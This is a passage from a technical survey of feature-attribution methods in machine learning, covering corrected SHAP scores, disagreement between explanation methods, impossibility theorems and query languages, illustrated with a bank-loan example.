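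Support for the critics has come from database research. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) studies how to divide responsibility for a query's answer among the facts in a database. Its counterpart of an abductive explanation is a minimal support, a set of facts that yields the answer and all of which are needed to do so. The paper describes a condition much like the critics' first two premises as very natural for databases, and it interprets the critics' work as showing that SHAP violates the equivalent condition for models. The analogy is imperfect, because in many queries an extra fact can only help to produce an answer, whereas a feature can count against a prediction, as self-employment does in example B.

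### Scores built from sufficient sets

The critics do not reject Shapley values. They blame the value function, and Létoffé and colleagues (2024) propose another:

u(S) = 1 if S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

The Shapley values for this function are the *corrected SHAP scores*. A feature's score is the share of feature orderings in which adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure voters' power by how often their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Corrected scores are never negative, add up to 1, and are zero exactly for irrelevant features.

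The scores would be the same if u(S) were 1 whenever altering the features in S could change the prediction. If feature i completes a sufficient set in one order, then in the reverse order the features before i cannot change the prediction, but they can once i joins them. So each order in which i is decisive for keeping the prediction corresponds to one in which i is decisive for changing it. The same score can therefore be used for both "what was enough?" and "what could have changed it?".

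*Formal feature attribution*, the simpler count mentioned earlier, is the share of abductive explanations that contain a feature. Cuartas Granada and colleagues call it an "unbiased" measure of influence. The Deegan–Packel index, borrowed from the study of voting, instead gives every abductive explanation equal credit and divides it equally among that explanation's features.

| Score | Example A | Example B | Regression tree |
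|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, averaging | (83, 27, 11, 11)/192 | (−1/8, 3/8) | (0, 1/4) |
| SHAP, baseline of zero | (7, 3, 1, 1)/12 | (−1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1) |
| Corrected SHAP | (7, 3, 1, 1)/12 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Formal feature attribution | (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Deegan–Packel | (5, 3, 2, 2)/12 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The last three rows agree where there is only one abductive explanation with one feature. In example A, they do not. Corrected SHAP gives the earlier default three times the score of low income, because the default needs only missing collateral to complete a sufficient set. Formal feature attribution ranks the two equally, because each occurs in one of the two explanations. (Corrected SHAP matches the zero baseline in example A because setting a feature to 0 never makes a refusal more likely there. A set that preserves the refusal when all other features are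 0 therefore preserves it in every case.)

"Unbiased" is too strong a word for formal feature attribution, since counting every explanation equally is itself a choice. Suppose the bank recorded high debts in nine separate ways, all true of the applicant, and any one of them could replace x4. There would then be ten abductive explanations, nine containing low income and one containing the earlier default, although the bank's policy had hardly changed. Corrected SHAP would still rank the default higher, because replacing low income with the default in any sufficient set leaves the set sufficient.

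Corrected SHAP also discards information. It treats a set of features that preserves the prediction in 99.9% of cases the same as one that preserves it in none. It also ignores the size of a change in output once the change exceeds the tolerance, which Létoffé and colleagues (2024) count as a virtue. They require that scores stay the same when the outputs are replaced with other numbers, as long as outputs that differed from the instance's still differ. This requirement makes sense for classes such as "cat" and "dog", but much less for a predicted price or a probability of default. A corrected score also has no sign, so it doesn't show an applicant which facts counted in their favour.

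Computing the corrected scores is also harder. When features are independent, an efficient method can compute exact SHAP scores for a class of logical circuits that includes binary decision trees. Létoffé and colleagues (2024) prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard for this class, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all such circuits.

### How far the rankings differ in practice

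Marques-Silva and colleagues built a program called nuSHAP to estimate the corrected scores. It draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes a sufficient set. Checking sufficiency against a large model would take too long, so nuSHAP checks it only against a sample of inputs.

They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 50 instances from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. To make the comparison fair, they gave nuSHAP the same inputs that SHAP had sampled. They measured agreement by *rank-biased overlap*, which combines the shares of features that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on up to the top five, with each step counting half as much as the one before.

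The table shows the mean overlap when SHAP's features are ranked by score and by absolute score. The last column gives the average overlap between two random rankings, calculated from the number of features.

| Dataset | Model | Features | By score | By absolute score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
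| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| connect_4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
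| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores. This is fair for MNIST, where no image had an overlap above 0.06, and nearly fair for coil2000. It is wrong for iris, where the mean overlap of 0.84 implies that both programs chose the same top feature for at least about 80% of instances. On the other datasets, agreement was well above chance but often poor. On clean1, the two programs must have shared a top feature in fewer than one in five cases when SHAP's features were ranked by score.

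With these weights, the overlap measure cannot reach 1 because it stops after five features. This explains why the overlap was never 1, which they also find surprising. Two identical rankings get 0.97, or 0.94 for iris, which has only four features. These are exactly the highest values reported for mux6 and iris, so some of the rankings probably matched perfectly.

Low overlap does not prove that SHAP is at fault, because the two programs estimate different quantities. SHAP's estimates also contain errors. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared them with exact SHAP scores on models small enough to allow this, the rankings almost never matched. The overlap experiment cannot separate this error from the effect of the new value function.

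Sampling adds a further source of error in nuSHAP. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe its scores as "guaranteed" not to mislead, but acknowledge that explanations from a sample may not fully match those of the model. In the two-applicant sample above, the bank refused (1,1,1,1) and granted a loan to (0,1,0,1). Either missing collateral or low income is enough to tell them apart, so the corrected scores for the refused applicant are (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0). The earlier default gets a score of zero, although it is relevant in the model.

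## How often explanation methods disagree in practice

The problem people usually meet at work is that two explanation methods return different lists of important features for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, for which they interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

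### Six measures on two short rankings

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. To see how they differ, take the bank that subtracts an applicant's debts from twice their income, and suppose it also adds 3 points for each year in the current job and 1 point for each £1,000 of savings. The applicant has an income of 30, debts of 20, five years in the job and savings of 4. The average applicant has 40, 15, two years and 11. Occlusion with two different baselines gives these scores:

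| Baseline | Income | Debts | Job | Savings | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 60 | −20 | 15 | 4 | Income, debts, job, savings |
| Average applicant | −20 | −5 | 9 | −7 | Income, job, savings, debts |

Four of the measures compare the top k features, ignoring signs when ranking them. The other two compare the order of any chosen set of features. Here k is 3 and the chosen set is all four features.

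| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both lists contain | 2/3 (income, job) |
| Rank agreement | Share that also has the same position | 1/3 (income) |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 (job) |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between a feature's two positions and n the number of features | 0.4 |
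| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 4/6 |

The same two lists score anywhere from 0 to 2/3 depending on the measure, so a level of disagreement means little unless the measure is named. Lists can also agree by chance. Any two sets of three features chosen from the same four must share at least two, so 2/3 is the lowest possible feature agreement here.

### Six methods on four datasets

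Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on eight models and four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, describes American criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending.

| Data | Finding |
|---|---|
| Defendants (7 features) | For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
| Loans (20 features) | Generally stronger disagreement than for defendants |
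| News articles | Rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Images, divided into patches | LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Images, pixel by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

The feature agreement reported for the defendants covers the top five of seven features. Two random lists would share 71% of their top five on average, so the fairly high values are weak evidence that the methods agree.

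On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Han and colleagues' test on linear models separates the methods into the same pairs, because the two pairs measure different things. Sampling noise can't explain the split, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized. They suggest that complex models cause different methods to produce "differently false explanations", but two correct explanations can also differ, as they do with the bank's two baselines.

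They also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendant data and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third how well the explanation matched intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations and could lead someone to discard the one that reveals a fault. One participant noted that an explanation based only on age and race might indicate biased data.

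Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. Seven had a personal rule for choosing between methods, five had no way to choose, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 participants.

### Where the differences come from

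Explanations of the same prediction can differ because the methods compute different quantities, the settings differ, or the method samples at random. They can also depend on which model was trained, since an equally accurate one might have used other features.

Sarpong and Commey argue that agreement between plain gradients and KernelSHAP would be strange, since they compute different things. Before calling a disagreement real, Sarpong and Commey would check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compare value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which covers flood detection from radar images, notes that even within a single method, occlusion, scores differ when the settings change.

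In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP while keeping the model fixed to see how much its explanations changed. Runs can differ because SHAP tools often fill in missing features from a small random sample of the data, which was 100 rows in this study. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs on the same neural network ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in 96–97% of runs. Rankings changed even though the straight-line distance between the two sets of scores never exceeded the study's threshold, because a tiny change can reorder features with nearly equal scores.

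Replacing the random sample with cluster averages made the runs agree much more with each other. But on the borrower data, their top three features differed from those computed with the full training data by more than the study's threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

Changing the model can matter even more. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP rankings wherever all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

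Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. The study's strongest evidence is that XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly, but XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so these models were probably identical. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, which could account for part of the gap. Models that predict the same class can still be very different functions, in which case their explanations should differ.

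When features are correlated, their importance rankings can change even between models of the same type. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports SHAP rankings from 50 XGBoost models trained on breast cancer data. The order of perimeter and area, which have a correlation of 0.98, flipped in 48% of cases. The paper also proves that no complete ranking of such features can be both faithful and stable.

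### SHAP and LIME when ages are rounded

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared the effect of a routine data-processing choice with each method's own noise. The model was a random forest that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Patel left the trained model unchanged but rounded each person's age to the midpoint of a range before the model received it. There were three, five or ten ranges, covering either equal spans of years or roughly equal numbers of people. With three equal spans, for example, every age under 41.3 became 29.2.

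Both SHAP and LIME sample at random, so their scores vary between runs even when nothing else changes. Patel measured this variation by running each method on the original ages with different random seeds, and called the typical change the *noise floor*. The table compares the noise floor with the effect of rounding ages for 120 people.

| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which age's score moved more than the noise floor | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
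| Median movement, as a multiple of the floor | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |
| Median rank correlation between two runs on original ages | 0.997 | 0.944 |
| Lowest median rank correlation between original and rounded ages | 0.979 | 0.986 |

Without the noise floor, LIME would have appeared to respond to rounding in all six conditions. The rankings hardly changed for either method, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Rounding would therefore make no noticeable difference to a reader who wants only a shortlist, but it could change the answer for someone who wants to know *how much* age mattered. Checking the predictions would not reveal this, because rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% had an unusually large change in age's SHAP score and no change of class.

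Patel offers three accounts of why SHAP responded more than LIME, and the experiment cannot tell them apart:

- By the efficiency condition, any change in the gap between the prediction and the average prediction has to appear in some SHAP score. LIME's linear model can absorb it in its constant term.
- LIME fits a straight line across unrounded ages, which may smooth over the steps that rounding creates.
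- LIME's greater sampling noise may hide an effect as large as SHAP's.

The noise account looks weakest because Patel used the same random draws before and after rounding, so much of the noise should cancel out. The smoothing account can be tested by making LIME's neighbourhood narrower than an age range. If the account is right, the effect should then appear.

The experiment covers only one feature, one dataset and one model, but *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found SHAP generally more stable than LIME across several datasets. Patel points out that a method that always returned the same scores would be perfectly stable, so neither result shows that SHAP is more accurate.

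### Making explanations agree

Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they measure the same thing and would go wrong in different ways. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that on wine-quality data, LIME's top feature was the same for practically every input across 27 models, while SHAP's top feature differed between models in 10–12% of cases. The paper attributes this to LIME's linear fit, which tends to pick out the same dominant feature whatever the model. If so, LIME's consistency comes more from its own method than from the models, which is a reason to be cautious about agreement.

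The simplest remedy for disagreement is to average the scores. Averaging many runs of one method reduces sampling noise and brings the scores closer to the quantity the method is meant to estimate. This justification doesn't extend to averaging different methods or baselines. For example, the bank applicant's two income scores average to 20, which is the correct score for a comparison with someone who earns £20,000, but no one requested that comparison.

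A more drastic remedy is to change the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks with an extra penalty whenever gradients and integrated gradients disagreed. On housing data, the pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, the penalty reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

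Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data to check that the explanations had not become meaningless. On the electricity data, LIME put a random feature in its top five 11.8% of the time without the penalty and 9.1% with it, while a random ranking would do so more than 98% of the time. So the explanations still separated useful features from useless ones, but the test doesn't measure whether they ranked the useful ones correctly.

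The penalty also made the networks closer to linear. Another technique that did this barely improved agreement, so linearity alone was not enough. That makes sense, because the methods can give different scores even for a linear model.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, find it paradoxical to change a model to suit the methods that are supposed to explain it. The objection is strongest for a model already in use, because explanations of its replacement, even if they agree, don't explain the decisions the original model has already made. A developer who hasn't chosen a model yet could reasonably give up a little accuracy for one that is easier to explain.

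*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between attribution methods to interactions and correlations between features. Without changing the model, it tries to divide the inputs into regions where these matter less. In example B, the paperwork check, self-employment has a non-zero SHAP score although it is irrelevant to the result. All applicants who have filed accounts pass, so any method that averages over this group alone gives self-employment a score of zero.

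On bike-rental data, dividing the inputs into at most eight regions left only 2% to 16% of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the methods compared. Agreement reached this way is better evidence than agreement from averaging or retraining, because it shows that the model behaves more simply within each region. But dividing the inputs also changes the comparison. In example B, filing accounts scores zero too, because everyone in the region has done so, and its importance appears only in the region's definition. Smaller regions make agreement easier to reach but less informative. In a region with only one applicant, every feature would score zero under every method that averages within it. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smoothly varying effects may require many regions.

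### Disagreement as information

Bove and colleagues also describe how disagreement can be useful. Conflicting explanations that are all faithful can give a fuller picture than any one of them, and some auditors treat disagreement as a sign that a model is fragile and needs investigation. In Thackshanaramana's results, a logistic regression and an XGBoost model agreed on the income class of 200 people in census data, but sex was consistently among the logistic regression's top three features and not among XGBoost's. A company choosing between the two models would want to know this.

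This view works only when people know why the explanations differ. Disagreement between two runs of SHAP mostly shows that the sample was too small or the scores were too close to rank. The bank applicant's two income scores are more useful together, because each is based on a different comparison. But if the bank chooses which score to show, it can pick the one that suits it.

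## What an explanation can and cannot reveal about a model

An explanation is evidence about a model, and how much someone can learn from it depends on which models they thought possible beforehand. In example B, the paperwork check "not x1, or x2", someone who knows only that the applicant at (1,1) passed has eight possible models left, since each of the other three inputs could have the output 0 or 1. If they also learn that {2} is an abductive explanation, they can conclude that (0,1) passes and that at least one of (0,0) and (1,0) fails, which leaves three models. The SHAP scores, (−1/8, 3/8), leave only one of the eight, because no two have the same scores.

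SHAP does so well here only because every output is 0 or 1. If the check could return any number, infinitely many models would output 1 at (1,1) and have these same scores. Here are two of them.

| Input | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second model | 2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

An applicant who gave up self-employment, moving from (1,1) to (0,1), would gain half a point in the first model and lose half a point in the second. We can't tell from the scores which model is the real one. Knowing that {2} is an abductive explanation would rule out both models, because it guarantees an output of 1 at (0,1).

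### The same score for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a whole family of attribution methods has this problem. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over a baseline, which is Shapley's efficiency condition. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. In symbols, with φ_j(f) for the score of feature j and X for a random baseline input:

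- Complete: Σ_j φ_j(f) = f(v) − E[f(X)].
- Linear: if f(z) = Σ_j f_j(z_j), then φ_j(f) = φ_j(f_j).

SHAP with marginal averaging and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are not.

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output minus the average baseline output. Suppose a bank awards points for income, and half the people in the baseline earn £10,000 and the other half £50,000. The table gives the points under two possible models, both of which are linear between the values shown.

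| Income (£1,000s) | 10 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Second model | 30 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

For an applicant who earns £30,000, income scores 50 − (30 + 50)/2 = 10 in both models, but earning another £1,000 adds a point in the first and subtracts one in the second. Adding separate terms for debts or savings would not change this, because linearity keeps the income score at 10. The score can also change while the local behaviour stays the same. If either model gave 70 points instead of 30 at £10,000, the income score would become −10, although its output would not change for anyone earning between £25,000 and £35,000.

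The general proof works the same way. We can keep any behaviour near the instance, attach a straight line further out, and choose its slope so that the baseline average produces the desired score. This requires a baseline with some values outside the neighbourhood and a model class that contains the resulting function. Neural networks with ReLU units, a very common type, meet the second condition because they can represent any piecewise linear function. Linear models do not meet it, and their scores do reveal the slopes.

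Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem in terms of hypothesis tests. Suppose someone wants to decide from the scores whether more income raises the output (the first hypothesis) or lowers it (the second). A test turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Its *specificity* is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, over all models for which it is true. Its *sensitivity* is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting it, over all models for which the second is true. The bank's two models have the same scores, so any test rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability p for both. Specificity is then at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p, which gives

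specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip already achieves a sum of 1. The no-free-lunch theorem for local approximation shows only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, possibly a distant one, whereas this result holds for the neighbourhood of the instance itself, however small. Plain gradients, by contrast, can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough.

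The scores can also mislead on average, even for simple models. For f(z) = az² − z at z = 1, with a baseline whose mean is 0 and whose mean square m is between 1/2 and 1, the score is a(1 − m) − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs whenever a is between 1/2 and 1/(1 − m), which happens at least 28% of the time if a comes from a standard normal distribution.

For someone who can run the model, it is simpler to change the feature and see what happens. One query at an income of £35,000 is enough to tell the bank's two models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random queries near the instance can detect whether a feature matters, provided the output cannot change faster than some known rate. The chance of missing a real effect shrinks by a constant factor with each query. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together,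 but about 20,000 are enough for ten features in one of their examples. A single feature can need very few. Their experiments used 20 queries to establish whether raising a feature would raise the output, whereas their SHAP settings for tabular data allowed up to 50,000 model evaluations per explanation.

### What someone can rule out after seeing an explanation

A loan applicant usually can't query the bank's model and has only the prediction and the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what such a person can safely conclude. They start from a class of models the person considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction narrows this class to the models that give the same output for that instance. The explanation narrows it further, to the models for which the same explanation would also be correct.

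An explanation can rule out some models without being useful. A decision tree is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient at the instance is nearly always zero. A zero gradient rules out trees that split exactly at the instance, but the remaining trees can still make any predictions elsewhere. Günther and colleagues therefore use a stricter test. They draw a random sample of inputs and list every combination of outputs, or *labelling*, that the remaining models can produce on it. An explanation is *informative* if, with positive probability over the choice of sample, this list is shorter than it would be given the prediction alone.

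| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slope; all polynomials | Functions with limited slope and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, marginal averaging | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
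| Anchor with precision 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the user also sees the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The proof for gradients starts with any differentiable function that gives the right prediction for the instance, and any finite sample that excludes the instance. Some neighbourhood of the instance contains none of the sample. The function can be bent inside this neighbourhood until it has the required gradient, without changing its outputs on the sample. Every labelling of the sample that was possible before the explanation is therefore still possible after it. Limiting the slope does not prevent this, because the slope could still change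 over an arbitrarily short distance.

Limiting the curvature does prevent it. Suppose an applicant scores 40 points, needs 50, and learns that each extra £1,000 of income currently adds 2 points. This rate alone doesn't guarantee anything about the score at an income £10,000 higher. But if the bank also guarantees that the rate changes by at most 0.1 for each £1,000, the applicant can work out that an extra £10,000 would add at least 2 × 10 − 0.1 × 10²/2 = 15 points, which is enough for the loan.

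SHAP scores draw on more of the model than a gradient does, but they depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the instance. A deep enough tree can fit any sample in tiny regions that avoid all such inputs. The same holds for sums of one-feature trees. For these models, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at the instance exactly, but this does not limit what the feature contributes at any other value.

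Anchors and counterfactuals are informative even without restrictions on the model if they guarantee the prediction throughout a region. A perfect anchor does this for every input its rule covers, but one with 95% precision allows exceptions anywhere inside the rule. All inputs closer than the nearest counterfactual get the same prediction as the original, though most software cannot guarantee that it finds the nearest one. Abductive explanations should be informative for the same reason as perfect anchors, at least when they fix categories or ranges, because an explanation that fixes an exact income covers almost nobody else.

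An explanation can count as informative while revealing very little, and Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. For example, their proof for counterfactuals on trees of depth 10, which have at most 1,024 leaves, rules out only labellings in which 1,023 other inputs all have different scores and keep the instance's class. No applicant could use that information. Their negative results also rest on a strict definition, since they count a model as ruled out only if the explanation makes it impossible, not merely unlikely.

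This strictness explains why seeing more explanations does not help in their framework. For the unrestricted classes, any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations or counterfactuals is still uninformative, and so is any finite number of imperfect anchors that do not overlap. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) reach a more positive result in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* by asking about average effects. Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a model for which this fails badly. A feature's scores are zero at every input that can occur, even though the model's output on those inputs depends on the feature, because the model's behaviour on impossible inputs cancels the scores. Shuffling each column of the data separately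 before computing the scores fixes this by including unrealistic combinations of values in the sample. A small average then implies that the feature has little effect on predictions.

### Equally good models with different explanations

So far, the question has been what an explanation reveals about one fixed model. Scientists and regulators often want to know about the data or about a lender's general practice, and then it matters whether another model, trained on the same data and just as accurate, would have the same explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that it often cannot. The paper considers rankings of features by their overall importance to a model and defines three requirements:

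- *Faithful*: if a model gives feature j more importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. (This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense.)

If training can produce one model that gives j more importance than k and another that does the reverse, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j. A stable ranking then puts j first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second.

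The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumption. *The Attribution Impossibility* justifies the assumption by symmetry. For example, a bank might record each applicant's income twice, once from payslips and once from bank statements, with both records equally reliable. If a model relies mainly on payslips, swapping the two inputs gives an equally accurate model that relies mainly on bank statements. Neural networks, boosted trees and most other common types of model allow such a swap.

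Correlation alone does not make a feature ranking unstable, despite the paper's subtitle, "No Feature Ranking Is Faithful, Stable, and Complete Under Collinearity". In the paper's simulations, two features with a correlation of 0.95 swapped places in about half of the comparisons between models when their effects were equal, but never when their effects were unequal.

The authors checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The main theorem needs no axioms beyond the existence of two models that rank the features in opposite orders. Lean also verified many further results, but some of these depend on axioms about how training behaves. According to one of these dependent results, when two features have a correlation of 0.95, boosted trees will split on the dominant one about ten times as often as on the other. In trained models, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6,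 depending on the depth of the trees. The Lean check guarantees that the prediction follows from the axioms, but only experiments can test whether the axioms describe real training.

Explanations of equally good models can also differ because the models are of different types. As Thackshanaramana points out, a feature's SHAP score in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so the score can't depend on the other features, as it can in a tree. More data will not remove this difference if the true relationship involves an interaction. Among neural networks of similar accuracy, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that attributions varied most when training started from different random weights, and less when the data was shuffled differently.

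Inspecting a network's internals does not necessarily yield a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two algorithms as descriptions of what a simple trained network computes. Each matched perfectly in several parts of the network.

Allowing ties avoids the impossibility. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging SHAP importance over 25 or more models and treating two features as tied if the difference between them is small compared with its variation. The second step is essential because two interchangeable features will rarely have exactly equal averages. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with five neural networks trained on artificial data in which x1 and x2 play identical roles. Four networks ranked x2 higher, and one, the second most accurate of the five, ranked x1 higher. Averaging their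 scores gave 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1, which wrongly suggests a real difference.

Laberge and colleagues keep only the comparisons on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. In their example, x1 and x2 both rank above x3, which ranks above x4, but the order of x1 and x2 is left undecided. This is more cautious than averaging, but it requires searching all such models, which their method can do only for certain types, such as linear models and random forests.

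An explanation of the bank's current model can still be correct. If that model relies on payslips, the bank should tell a refused applicant so, even if next year's model will rely on bank statements.

### Whether real models are worst cases

The three impossibility results assume different things, so the objection that real models are not worst cases does not affect them equally.

| | Bilodeau and colleagues | Günther and colleagues | *The Attribution Impossibility* |
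|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations covered | Complete and linear scores | Gradients, SHAP, anchors, counterfactuals | Any importance ranking |
| Models considered | All in a rich class | All in a rich class | Those that training can produce |
| What is impossible | Beating a guess about local behaviour | Ruling out any labelling of a sample | One full ranking that is faithful to every model |
| Ways to avoid it | Query the model, or use a simpler class | Limit the model's complexity, or guarantee a region | Allow ties |

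The first two results compare the real model with any rival that has the same explanation, even one that no training procedure would produce. Trained models seem much more predictable than this comparison suggests. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) shows that one gradient reveals all the coefficients of a linear model, and that roughly h log h gradients are usually enough to copy a two-layer network with h hidden units. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 studies, reports that explanations also help attackers copy larger networks. For one handwritten-digit network, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries instead of 1,000 ordinary ones.

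Bilodeau and colleagues answer the objection with experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

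These experiments show that reading SHAP scores as directions of change is unreliable, but not that the scores contain no information about trained networks. To guess the direction of an effect, the test checked only whether the score was above some threshold. That would fail even for the bank that subtracts debts from twice the income. Its applicant earns £10,000 less than the average applicant, so income scored −20, and the test would tend to indicate that more income hurts. Dividing the score by the difference in income would give the correct answer, 2 points for each extra £1,000. The same problem may explain why integrated gradients usually did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no one is below the minimum and the sign of the score is therefore less misleading.

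How much the objection matters depends on how someone will use the explanation. A developer looking for a bug can treat a SHAP score as a lead and check it with a few queries, so the score only has to be right fairly often. An applicant who takes a second job because of an explanation, without being able to test the model first, needs the kind of guarantee that the theorems show is missing.

The objection is weakest against *The Attribution Impossibility*, which needs only two models that ordinary training produces. Its survey covered 77 public datasets, with 20 boosted-tree models trained on each. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features was ranked in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. But datasets with more features have many more pairs, and the survey counts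 a swap near the bottom of a long list as much as a swap at the top.

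## Query languages for stating explanations

Every notion so far has come with its own definition, and often its own algorithm. Database users avoid this duplication by describing the records they want in a query language such as SQL and leaving the software to work out how to find them. In *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) proposed treating a trained model as the database, so that a notion such as "abductive explanation" becomes a fixed query that anyone can run on any model and instance.

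With a common language, people can combine notions, for example by searching for one set of features that explains two refusals. Researchers can also prove results about all the language's queries at once, such as how much computation they need. It is difficult to design a language that covers the notions people use but excludes queries that take too much computation to answer. FOIL, the first attempt, left out some of those notions and allowed some of those queries.

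### Building explanations from inputs with blanks

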